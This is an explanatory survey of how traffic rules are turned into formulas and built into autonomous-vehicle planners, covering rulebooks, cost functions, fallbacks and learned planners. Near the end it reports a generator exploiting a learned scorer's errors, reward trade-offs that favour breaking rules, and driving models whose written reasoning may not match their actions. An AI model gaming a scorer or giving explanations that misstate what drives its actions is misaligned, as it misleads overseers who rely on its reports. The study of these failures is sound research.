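Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules show how much work lies between a statute and a formula. They first collected the relevant rules from the German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and legal commentary. They then restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it. After that they defined the terms the rule needs, such as "in the same lane", and finally wrote the formula. In simplified form, the safe-distance rule is:

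$$\text{always}\big(\text{sameLane} \land \text{ahead} \land \lnot\,\text{recentCutIn} \rightarrow \text{gap} > d_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

"Recent" means within the last 3 seconds. Without this exception, the ego vehicle would break the rule every time another driver moved into the gap in front of it.

In a test on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them on German motorways, only 63% kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed limit, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The safe-distance formula requires only 7 metres when both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, but far more when a car is catching up with a slower one. A car at 35 m/s behind a lorry at 25 m/s needs 42 metres, so cars catching up with slower vehicles may account for many of the distance violations.

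Another way to make vague duties precise is to take the threshold from human behaviour, but these results complicate that approach. Manas and colleagues describe a system that analysed hundreds of lane changes to determine how much sideways movement normally counts as interfering with another driver. Courts judge what is reasonable in a similar way. However, if most drivers follow too closely, a threshold taken from their driving will permit following too closely.

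The intersection rules cover stop signs, traffic lights, priority and left turns, and here too the engineers had to supply numbers. A car at a stop sign must stand still for 3 seconds within 1 metre of the line. At a yellow light, it must stop if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, which is low given that most of them never passed a stop sign and so could not break it. Those that broke the rule mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

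Both sets of rules use metric temporal logic, a relative of STL, and give only a verdict of true or false. In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. A car that stops slightly too late gets the same verdict as one that drives straight through a red light, whereas their robustness scores would be very different.

The intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assume the ego vehicle has a clear view. A car that followed only these rules would not have to yield at a pedestrian crossing.

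Researchers are trying to automate some of this work, often with language models. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog, a logic-programming language. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from laws and regulations. Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. They consider it safer for legal experts to write the rules in a restricted form of English, which a program converts into temporal logic in the same way every time.

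### Can people check the formulas?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, could interpret signal temporal logic (STL). The participants read sets of STL constraints for a player in a simple capture-the-flag game and judged whether the constraints would keep the player safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. Siu and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the belief, common among researchers, that such specifications are inherently readable enough for checking a system.

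Such mistakes matter because software applies a formula as written. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about a related logic, notes that nothing alerts users who have misunderstood their own formula.

Halder and colleagues reply that in engineering practice, experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. That may reduce errors in writing the formulas, but lawyers and regulators also need to understand a car's rules, and few are experts in logic. The German procedure helps because lawyers review the plain-language version, and only the engineers have to check that the formula matches it. They can do this partly by testing the formula instead of reading it. Maierhofer and colleagues built scenarios by hand for every intersection rule, including one in which a car ignores another car's priority, and checked that the formulas gave the right results.

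### When the rules conflict

If the speed limit on a motorway is 65 mph and most drivers are doing 80, a planner with one rule for keeping to the limit and another for keeping up with traffic has to break one of them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) points out that either choice could increase the risk of a crash.

Careful design can prevent some conflicts. RSS derives a separate limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration from each nearby car, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If RSS also required the ego vehicle to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once.

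Engineers can also write exceptions into a rule. Manas and colleagues describe a system in which the ban on crossing a solid line has an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle. Halder and colleagues consider it impractical to list every exception in advance, and prefer to rank the rules and let the planner resolve conflicts as they arise. Crossing the line is lawful under a written exception, but under a ranking it still counts as a violation, even if the car did it to follow a more important rule.

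In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, developed a general way to rank rules. A rule is a function $r$ that assigns each possible outcome $x$, made up of the trajectories of all road users, a violation $r(x) \ge 0$, where 0 means full compliance. A speeding rule might multiply the time spent over the limit by the greatest excess speed. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a planner that cannot avoid a collision would still choose a slower one.

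A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, which is a relation $\le$ that ranks them by importance. Every rule satisfies $r \le r$, and if $r_1 \le r_2$ and $r_2 \le r_3$, then $r_1 \le r_3$. Two rules can be incomparable, meaning that neither $r_1 \le r_2$ nor $r_2 \le r_1$ holds. The rulebook then compares outcomes as follows:

$$x \text{ is at least as good as } y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

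So $x$ can be worse than $y$ on one rule only if it is better on a more important rule.

For example, suppose a broken-down van partly blocks the ego vehicle's lane. The car should not get stuck, should pass at least 1 metre from the van, and should not cross the solid line. It has four possible paths, none of which causes a collision:

| Path | Stuck (1 = yes) | Clearance missing (m) | Distance over the line (m) | Weighted sum |
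|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Cross the line slightly | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Swing wide | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The weighted sum uses a weight of 1 for being stuck, 2 for each metre of missing clearance and 1 for each metre over the line. Crossing slightly has the lowest total, so the planner chooses it. But if the van stood 0.6 metres further out, the car would have to cross the line by 1.2 metres to keep its clearance. Waiting would then have the lowest total, so the car would stay behind the van until someone moved it. The engineer could increase the weight for being stuck, but a different scene might need a different value. Halder and colleagues describe this dependence on the scenario, and the tuning it requires, as a main drawback of weights.

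A lexicographic order compares options by the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. Suppose a van sticks out into the car's lane, and the rules are to avoid getting stuck, keep clearance from the van, and stay within the line. If the rules are ranked in that order, the car crosses the line slightly to keep its clearance. If the line ranks above clearance, the car stays in its lane and squeezes past. In both cases, as long as there is a way past, waiting is the worst option however far the van sticks out, because it breaks the top rule.

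Under this order, a tiny difference on a higher-ranked rule can outweigh a large difference on a lower-ranked one. Suppose clearance ranks above staying inside the line, and only two paths remain. The first falls 0.30 metres short of the required clearance and crosses the line by 1.5 metres. The second falls 0.31 metres short and crosses by 0.29 metres. The planner picks the first to gain 1 centimetre of clearance. Halder and colleagues address this by sorting violations into bands. If all shortfalls above 0.2 and up to 0.4 metres count as equal, the two paths tie on clearance, and the planner picks the second because it crosses the line by less. The problem remains at the edges of the bands, because 0.40 and 0.41 metres still count as different.

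In a rulebook, the engineer can rank "don't get stuck" highest and leave the rules on clearance and the line incomparable. Crossing slightly is then better than swinging wide, and squeezing past is better than waiting, but the rulebook doesn't rank crossing slightly against squeezing past. Halder and colleagues object that the planner still has to choose one. Censi and colleagues regard leaving some rules unranked as an advantage, since a regulator can fix only the priorities that matter to it and let developers add the rest until the order is complete. A rulebook can also reproduce the other two methods. Wongpiromsarn explains that a weighted sum corresponds to rules of equal rank, and a lexicographic order to rules in a strict ranking. Wongpiromsarn also extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes.

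Rulebooks offer one way to handle differences between jurisdictions. For example, most US states allow a right turn at a red light, while Germany allows it only where there is a green-arrow sign. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook to which engineers add local rules and priorities. They prove that adding a priority between two unranked rules, or a new rule below all the others, never reverses an existing strict preference between outcomes. The proof doesn't cover a local rule that must outrank some of the existing ones. Adding such a rule can change decisions that engineers have already checked, so they would have to check them again.

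## How does a symbolic decision limit the path the car may drive?

A rule about red lights produces a decision to stop, but the car needs a trajectory. Engineers can pass the decision to the trajectory planner in four main ways, which the table orders by strictness. The strictest keeps illegal options out of the planner's search, and the loosest only checks the planner's finished output.

| Interface | What passes across it | At a red light |
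|---|---|---|
| Removing manoeuvres | A list of allowed manoeuvres | "Drive through" is not on the list |
| Hard bounds | Limits that every trajectory must respect | The car must stay behind the stop line |
| Penalties | A cost for breaking each rule | Each metre past the line makes a trajectory worse |
| Checking | A verdict on a finished trajectory | A trajectory that crosses the line fails |

### Removing forbidden manoeuvres

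Many rule-based planners choose manoeuvres with a state machine. To ban overtaking, the software blocks the switch into the overtaking state. The trajectory planner then never receives a request to overtake.

*Traffic Regulation-aware Path Planning with Regulation Databases and Vision-Language Models* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2025) connects a state machine to a database of traffic regulations. A vision-language model, which produces text from images, describes the scene, and the software uses the description to find the regulations that apply. According to Manas and colleagues, the system disables overtaking when it detects a no-passing zone.

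A regulation database needs someone to encode the regulations. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, search the original texts instead:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene from camera images and writes a short search query.
2. A search program compares the query with laws, driving manuals and court cases, and picks the five sentences closest to it in meaning.
3. A language model sorts these sentences into mandatory rules and safety guidelines, and judges each candidate action against them.
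4. The system keeps only the actions that comply with both.

The candidate actions come from the route. If the route turns left, the candidates are to turn left at the current speed, while accelerating, or while slowing down. To move the system from Boston to Singapore, engineers replace the documents, and the system then rejects a right turn at a red light.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on 360 written scenarios and 140 with real images. In the hardest written scenarios, the language model GPT-4o correctly judged whether actions were legal in 86% of cases without the retrieved rules, compared with 99% for the full system. With real images, the full system scored between 91% and 95%, depending on the city. Some errors came from mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one, which can lead the system to treat an illegal lane change as legal.

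The list can also end up empty, and Cai and colleagues describe no fallback for that case. Even when the list is correct, a manoeuvre such as "go forward while slowing down" doesn't specify how hard to brake or where to stop, so some trajectories that fit a legal manoeuvre can still be illegal. In the 2024 version of the paper, Cai and colleagues leave these details to separate planning and control modules.

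After finding the right rule, the car must also determine whether it applies to its lane, because a sign above a road may apply to one lane and not the next. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) trains models to work out whether a sign's rule applies to the ego vehicle. In *Driving by the Rules*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose storing such rules in the map, attached to the lanes they govern. The planner could then look up a lane's rules without interpreting the sign again.

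Another option is to translate the regulations into a program before using them. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), one language model writes the program, a second checks whether it matches the regulations, and a compiler checks that it is well formed. This process repeats until the program passes both checks. The compiler can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning, so catching one depends on the second language model. The system predicts the motion of road users, but a planner could use the same kind of program.

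### Hard bounds on the trajectory

A trajectory planner often works by optimisation. It searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost, where the cost might include harsh braking and lost time, among the trajectories that satisfy a set of constraints. For a red light, the constraints include:

$$s(t) \le s_{\text{stop}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{braking}(t) \le b_{\max}$$

Here $s(t)$ is the car's position along its path, $s_{\text{stop}}$ is the position of the stop line, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking available. *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (2026) says model predictive control is popular partly because it can handle such constraints each time it plans a short way ahead.

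Choosing a manoeuvre first can make the optimisation easier. A car can pass a parked van on the left or the right, but every path between those two goes through the van. Once the symbolic layer has chosen the left, the optimiser only needs a bound that keeps the car to the left of the van. If the left side is too narrow, the optimiser finds no solution, even if there is room on the right.

Hard bounds can also fail when the car is too close to obey. A car travelling at speed $v$ needs braking of $v^2/2d$ to stop within distance $d$. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 m/s², the limit that Halder and colleagues use in their 2026 simulations:

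| Distance to the stop line | Braking needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.4 m/s² | Ordinary stop |
| 10 m | 7.2 m/s² | Emergency stop |
| 8 m | 9.0 m/s² | No solution |

In the last case, the car needs at least 9 metres to stop, so it will cross the line by at least 1 metre. Every trajectory breaks the bound, and the optimiser rejects them all, including the one that stops 1 metre past the line. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 14.4 metres to stop, so even the 10-metre case has no solution.

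A car that can safely stand still has time to get help. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025), an obstacle blocks a lane with solid markings on both sides, so the car stops. After 25 seconds at a standstill, a remote operator takes over the decision and extends the permitted area to include the hard shoulder. The planner then finds a path around the obstacle, the operator confirms it, and the car returns to its lane. An operator can't help a moving car 8 metres from a red light in this way, because the car reaches the line in less than a second.

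### Penalties in the cost function

Engineers can guarantee that a solution exists by replacing the bound with a penalty. Halder and colleagues' 2025 planner multiplies the violation of an STL rule by a weight and adds it to the other costs. The penalty rules out no trajectory, so the optimiser always has one to select, but the one it selects may break a rule that the car could have obeyed.

For example, suppose the cost of a stop is

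$$\text{cost} = w \times (\text{metres past the line}) + b^2$$

where $b$ is a steady braking rate in m/s² and $w$ is the weight on the rule. From 12 metres per second, the car stops after $72/b$ metres. Minimising the cost, with braking still limited to 8 m/s², gives:

| Distance to the line | Stopping point with $w = 1$ | Stopping point with $w = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | At the line | At the line |
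| 10 m | 11.8 m past it | At the line |
| 8 m | 13.8 m past it | 1 m past it |

With a weight of 1, the planner behaves correctly from 30 metres. From 10 metres it stops the car well inside the junction, because braking gently reduces the total penalty by more than crossing the line adds to it. An engineer who tested only the ordinary stop would miss the problem. A weight of 20 works in all three cases, but the engineer has to check that it doesn't override more important rules, such as keeping clear of a pedestrian beside the lane.

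Many planners use both bounds and penalties. *DRIVE* (2025) learns soft rules from expert driving and combines them with physical safety constraints in one optimisation problem. In *Optimal Trajectory Planning with Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering*, Zalev (2025) uses linear inequalities to keep a parking car clear of obstacles at each point on its path, and penalty terms to enforce limits on steering, acceleration and speed.

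Such planners can be fast enough for a moving car. *A Real-time Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Planner for Autonomous Vehicles with Semantic Graph Optimization* (2025) represents the space between fixed obstacles as corridors and the movements of other road users as links in a graph. Its planner then optimises several objectives together. When merging into dense traffic from a curved ramp, it took 12.63 milliseconds per run on average and 29.48 milliseconds at most.

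### Choosing which rule to break

When no trajectory obeys every rule, the planner needs a ranking of violations. Minimum-violation planning uses this ranking, often a lexicographic order, to find the least bad trajectory.

In their 2026 paper, Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle that blocks the ego vehicle's lane. Avoiding a collision ranks highest, followed by making progress and then staying in the lane. For each rule, the planner sorts the size of the violation into numbered bands, where 0 means no violation. This step is called quantisation. A collision can only be 0 or 1, lost progress runs from 0 to 6, and lane departure from 0 to 3. The five candidate trajectories get these values:

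| Trajectory | Collision | Lost progress | Lane departure | Packed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The packed cost combines the three values into one number by writing their binary digits side by side, with the most important rule on the left. Collision takes one digit, lost progress three and lane departure two. For the best trajectory this gives 0 001 01, which is 5. Programmers call this bit-shifting, because it moves each value a fixed number of binary places to the left. The result is the same as multiplying collision by 32 and lost progress by 4, then adding both to lane departure.

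A lower-ranked rule can never outweigh a higher-ranked one, because it has too few digits to add up to one step of the higher-ranked rule. Suppose three rules have four binary digits each, so their values run from 0 to 15. If the values in rank order are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the packed cost is $256a + 16b + c$. A trajectory with the values (0, 3, 15) has a packed cost of 63, and one with (0, 4, 0) has a packed cost of 64. The planner picks the first because it is one band better on the middle rule, even though it breaks the lowest-ranked rule as badly as the scale allows.

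This is still a weighted sum, but the number of bands determines the weights, so nobody has to tune them against one another. The engineer must choose the band width for each rule. A violation might be in metres, metres per second or some abstract measure of comfort. Halder and colleagues leave automatic scaling to future work.

A single number lets the planner use an ordinary solver. The usual alternative is to minimise the violation of the top rule, fix that minimum as a constraint, and repeat this for each rule down the list. With 12 rules, that means 12 searches, each with more constraints than the one before.

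Halder and colleagues' solver starts with a simple sequence of steering and acceleration commands. It makes 1,000 random variations, simulates the car's motion for each, and shifts the sequence towards those with lower costs. After 20 rounds with ever smaller variations, and about 11,000 simulated trajectories, it returns the best one found. The solver doesn't need a smooth cost function, which matters because the packed cost jumps between whole numbers.

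They compared the two methods on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, with 12 rules for things such as collisions, safe distances, speed limits and giving way to ambulances. The packed method took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan, and the sequential method took 4.9 seconds. The sequential method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, the two methods produced trajectories of nearly the same quality.

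In one scenario, the ego vehicle is about to turn left at a busy junction when an ambulance approaches from behind. The ego vehicle moves to the right, lets the ambulance pass and returns to its lane. It then plans to cross because a waiting car seems likely to remain stopped. When that car pulls out, the ego vehicle brakes hard and then follows it. The planner could not have predicted this because it assumes that every road user will keep its current velocity.

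A plan that takes 0.38 seconds to compute is slow for a moving car, which covers about 4.6 metres in that time at 12 metres per second. The simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, so the planner could not have kept up with it in real time, even on a workstation processor. Halder and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a solver of this type can simulate many trajectories in parallel and can stop early and return the best plan found so far. They have not yet tested the 2026 planner on a real car.

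Wide bands can also hide differences between trajectories. In the broken-down vehicle example, two of the trajectories pass the vehicle without returning to the lane. In an exact comparison, the one that makes more progress would rank higher, but both fall into the same progress band, so the one that stays closer to the lane gets the lower packed cost. Halder and colleagues measured the effect on a simple mathematical system with eight conflicting rules. With five bands per rule, the planner broke the second most important rule more than necessary, which allowed it to satisfy the third. Narrower bands brought the results closer to the exact ranking.

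How an engineer measures violations of a rule can matter as much as the rule's rank. If the red-light rule is measured only by whether the car crossed the line, stopping 1 metre past it ties with driving through, and the next rule breaks the tie. If that rule favours progress, the car drives through the red light. In their tests, Halder and colleagues measure collisions as yes or no, so a slow collision and a fast one count as equally bad under that rule. They note that engineers could use more than two levels.

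### Checking a finished trajectory

Manas and colleagues explain that if a finished trajectory breaks a rule, the system rejects it or a safety supervisor intervenes. One monitor in their survey continuously checks speed limits and distances between vehicles, and can trigger emergency braking.

After rejecting a path, the system needs another one. *SAGE* (2026), which predicts a vehicle's path through roadworks, generates a pool of possible paths and selects one with help from a language-based module. If the selected path fails a check, the program searches the pool for one that passes and is close to the rejected path in score and position. If the module produces no usable output, the program selects a path by geometry alone.

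This works only if the pool contains an acceptable path. *SAGE* therefore measures the quality of the best path in the pool separately from how much quality is lost when the program chooses a path. Better guidance can help if the program failed to choose a good path that was in the pool, but if there was none, the engineers have to improve how the program generates paths.

Halder and colleagues place their planner in a longer sequence of fallbacks:

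1. An ordinary planner looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule.
2. If it fails, a repair program may try to correct the trajectory.
3. If no trajectory obeys every rule, the minimum-violation planner finds the least bad one.
4. A safety operator or an automated verification system approves or rejects this trajectory, because it breaks a rule on purpose.
5. If the trajectory is rejected, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

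The car keeps moving while each step runs. Suppose a checker rejects a plan when the car is 10 metres from a red light. The fallback is an emergency stop, which needs a deceleration of 7.2 m/s² and is still possible. If computing the stop takes another 0.2 seconds, the car travels 2.4 metres and then needs about 9.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can provide. A fallback is therefore more reliable if the car computes it alongside every normal plan.

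### Switching decisions while the car is moving

A symbolic decision changes abruptly even when the car's speed and position change gradually, so small estimation errors near a threshold can make it switch back and forth between frames. For example, Maierhofer and colleagues' rule for yellow lights requires the car to stop if it can do so with braking of no more than 4 m/s². At 12 m/s, stopping at that limit takes 18 metres, so the car must stop if perception estimates the distance to the line as 18.2 metres but may go if the estimate is 17.8 metres.

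If the decision switches every tenth of a second, the car brakes at 4 m/s² about half the time, so its average braking is only about 2 m/s². At that rate it needs 36 metres to stop, twice the distance it has. Keeping to either decision would have been better than switching.

Engineers can reduce flicker by making a decision harder to reverse than to make. For example, once the car has decided to stop at a yellow light, it might keep to that decision unless stopping would require braking harder than 6 m/s². But the car may then keep to a decision after the scene has changed, so urgent events, such as a pedestrian stepping out, must be able to override it.

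Delay is a separate problem. The table shows what happens if a red light is 30 metres away and the car keeps travelling at 12 metres per second until the decision to stop arrives:

| Delay | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 24 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 18 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 12 m | 6.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 6 m | 12.0 m/s² |

In Cai and colleagues' road test, where a human drove and the system ran alongside, a decision took about 1 second without an explanation and 2 seconds with one. They consider this fast enough for high-level decisions in most driving scenarios. In this example, though, the car can stop in time by braking firmly if the decision comes without an explanation, but the extra second for an explanation makes stopping in time impossible. To allow for delay, a planner can first plan to stop at the line, then remove that bound when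 the slower module confirms that the car may go, but the car will sometimes slow down for a green light.

The chosen manoeuvre may also be impossible to drive. "Turn right" is a valid manoeuvre in the list at any speed, but taking a curve with a 10-metre radius at 12 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of $12^2/10 = 14.4$ m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The trajectory planner can detect this if its model of the car is detailed enough. *DRIVE* uses a simple model that updates position from velocity and velocity from acceleration. Without further limits, such a model allows the car to slide sideways. Halder and colleagues' model excludes sideways sliding because it includes the wheelbase, the steering angle and the speed at which the steering can turn, but it still needs a limit on sideways acceleration to exclude the fast turn.

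### What the controller can repair

The controller can correct small differences between the planned and actual motion. If the road slopes downhill and the car gets 30 centimetres ahead of its trajectory, the controller brakes a little harder. It can do this only while the brakes have spare capacity. An ordinary stop at 2.4 m/s² leaves plenty, but an emergency stop at 7.2 m/s² leaves very little.

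The controller can't make the car follow a physically impossible trajectory. On the wet road, where braking is limited to 5 m/s², a car that starts braking 8 metres before the line stops 6.4 metres past it, however good the controller is. The controller also can't correct a decision that keeps switching between stopping and going. It could smooth out the alternating commands, but the result would be gentle braking, which is too weak to stop the car at the line.

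The controller also can't choose a different manoeuvre, because it has no information about whether stopping inside the junction would be safer than driving through. It can measure that the car is slowing less than planned. If the system sends that measurement back to the planner, the planner can lower its limit on available braking and choose again at the next update.

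## How does a learned planner decide, and how can rules be built into it?

A learned planner computes a trajectory from the scene using weights learned in training. Engineers choose the planner's inputs, the form of its output and the training objective, and they can build rules into any of these.

### Imitating recorded drivers

In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a camera-based planner that works in four steps:

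1. A vision network turns images from four cameras into a compact set of numbers that represent the scene.
2. A second network, the generator, combines these with the ego vehicle's own motion and produces 64 candidate trajectories. Each has eight positions and headings, half a second apart.
3. A third network, the scorer, predicts how each candidate would do on safety, progress and comfort.
4. The planner selects the candidate with the best predicted score.

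A simpler imitation planner produces one trajectory and skips the scoring. In training, it receives a recorded scene, and the software measures how far its planned positions $p_t$ are from the human driver's positions $h_t$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - h_t \rVert$$

An optimiser then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times over the recordings. On the road there is no human trajectory to compare with, so the planner runs the calculation with its final weights.

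Distance from the human's path is a crude measure of how well a planner drives. If the human passed a parked car with half a metre to spare, a plan 0.6 metres further from the car has the same loss as one 0.6 metres closer, which would hit it. Recordings also contain only one choice per scene. If some drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a planner that outputs a single trajectory may choose a path between the two, which hits the obstacle. Producing many candidate trajectories avoids this, but only if training doesn't pull them all towards the one recorded path.

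### How small errors grow

Suppose the recorded drivers nearly always stayed within 30 centimetres of the centre of their lane. An imitation planner steers slightly too far left, and the car drifts 2 centimetres with each update. After two seconds it is 40 centimetres off centre. The recordings contain few views of the road from there, and few examples of steering back, because the drivers seldom went that far out. The planner's next output is therefore less reliable, and the car may drift further.

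A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the planner makes a serious mistake at any one step in a familiar situation. In an open-loop test, the recording puts the car back each time, so the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is $\varepsilon T$. In a closed loop, the worst case is that one mistake takes the car into unfamiliar situations and every later step is wrong too. A mistake at step $t$ then spoils the remaining $T - t$ steps, and the total is about

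$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon (T - t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

At ten steps a second and a mistake rate of 1 in 10,000, the calculation for one minute gives 0.06 bad steps in open loop and 18 in closed loop. Real planners often recover from mistakes, so they make fewer than 18 bad steps.

Test software can hide the problem even in closed-loop tests, which should expose it. Bench2Drive is a widely used benchmark of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around one difficult situation. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often ignores the steering implied by the planner's trajectory and steers towards the next point on the route instead. This brings a drifting car back on course, and in some scenarios it happens in more than half of all frames.

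They switched this off for two well-known end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route subset. UniAD's success rate fell from 30% to zero, and its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell from 53 to 20. VAD's results hardly changed. A dummy planner that ignored its cameras and drove towards the route points at 5 metres per second scored 49. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's drop is large enough to suggest that the controller had been doing much of its steering.

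### Learning by driving

Reinforcement learning deals with drift by letting the planner make its own mistakes in training. A common form, called actor-critic, uses two networks. The actor receives the current state of the scene and outputs an action, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. The simulator moves every road user forward by one step and returns a reward $r$. The critic estimates the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

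$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action in similar states if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if the return was lower. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 5 seconds ahead is multiplied by $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$, so the actor can learn to brake well before a collision. To produce a trajectory after training, the software applies the actor's action to a model of the car, gives the resulting state back to the actor, and repeats.

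This way, the planner practises recovering from its own errors, but it learns only what the reward measures. If the reward covers only progress and collisions, the planner is not penalised for driving past a pedestrian with 10 centimetres to spare.

*DriveZero* (2026) reports a planner trained this way that outscored the recorded human drivers, by 95.8 to 94.8, on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings. NAVSIM asks for one plan per scene and follows it for four seconds among road users who move as they did in the recording. The score for a scene is

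$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5\,(\text{time to collision}) + 5\,(\text{progress}) + 2\,(\text{comfort})}{12}$$

where each part runs from 0 to 1 and collisions count only if the ego vehicle is at fault. The human drivers have almost full marks for everything except progress, where they get 87.5%. The learned planner gets 91.5% for progress and slightly less than the humans for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It also received exact positions and not camera images. A second, camera-based planner then learned from it.

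### Traffic rules as rewards and scores

If a traffic rule is already written in signal temporal logic, its robustness can serve as the reward. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) does this for three rules of German motorway driving: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than the traffic to the left, and staying in the rightmost lane where a sign forbids overtaking.

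The overtaking rule shows why learning might help. The motion planner looks 2 seconds ahead, which is 50 metres at 25 metres per second. If the car is halfway past a long lorry when the no-overtaking sign comes within that range, it may have no room to return to the right lane and so be forced to break the rule, even though every earlier plan obeyed it. The critic's estimate includes rewards beyond the end of the plan, so it can give the left lane a lower value before the sign is within range.

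Huang and colleagues replace the actor with an ordinary motion planner, which generates drivable, collision-free trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. They add the critic's estimate, with its sign reversed, to that cost. In a test with a road sign at 300 metres, the learned estimate began to penalise the left lane at about 230 metres, while a check of the rule within the planning range began to do so at 250 metres. The difference gives roughly a second of extra warning at motorway speed. The evidence is mainly maps like the one from this test and training curves, without counts of how often the car broke each rule. The critic learned the rule about faster driving poorly, because that rule depends on the movements of many vehicles.

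The reward also includes progress, because otherwise a car could obey every rule by barely moving. As with a penalty in a cost function, training favours breaking a rule if the penalty is smaller than the reward for the extra progress.

*CLOVER* uses rules to rank plans. NAVSIM's scoring rules require the positions of all road users over the next four seconds, which are available in a recording but not to a car on the road. Ang and colleagues therefore train the scorer to predict the rule-based scores from the camera images and the candidate trajectory. They also use the rules to find good alternatives to the human driver's path, for example with a different speed or position in the lane, and train the generator to propose these as well. They then alternate between correcting the scorer on the latest candidates and training the generator towards candidates with high predicted scores.

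This raised the NAVSIM score from 93.7 to 94.5. The alternation is essential, because updating the generator and the scorer together dropped the score below 10. Training directly for a high predicted score can exploit the scorer's errors and produce bad trajectories that it rates highly.

Even the finished scorer makes mistakes. About one in thirty candidates with a predicted score of at least 0.95 had a true score below 0.90. The best of the 64 candidates averaged 0.99 under the real rules, while the plan it chose averaged 0.94, so a better plan was often available. The car uses only the learned estimate of the rules and doesn't check the chosen plan against the rules themselves.

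### Models that write out their reasoning

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, generates text about the scene, such as "The car should stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk," and outputs a trajectory. If the text determined the trajectory, software could check the text against traffic rules before the car moved, and investigators could read it after a crash.

The models connect text to motion in different ways. In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, a language model writes a sentence stating a decision and its cause. A second network then turns random numbers into a trajectory in a few small steps, with access to the images, the navigation instruction and the sentence. In AutoVLA, the same model writes the reasoning and then the motion, using special tokens that stand for short movements. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some other designs produce the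 text and the trajectory separately from the same image features, so the text may only explain the action afterwards.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's text affects its trajectory by editing the text and having the model generate the trajectory again. A harmless paraphrase also shifts the trajectory a little, so they subtracted that effect. The table gives the remaining shift as a share of the shift caused by blanking out the cameras. It also shows how often the car's planned path ended on the side stated in the text.

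| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

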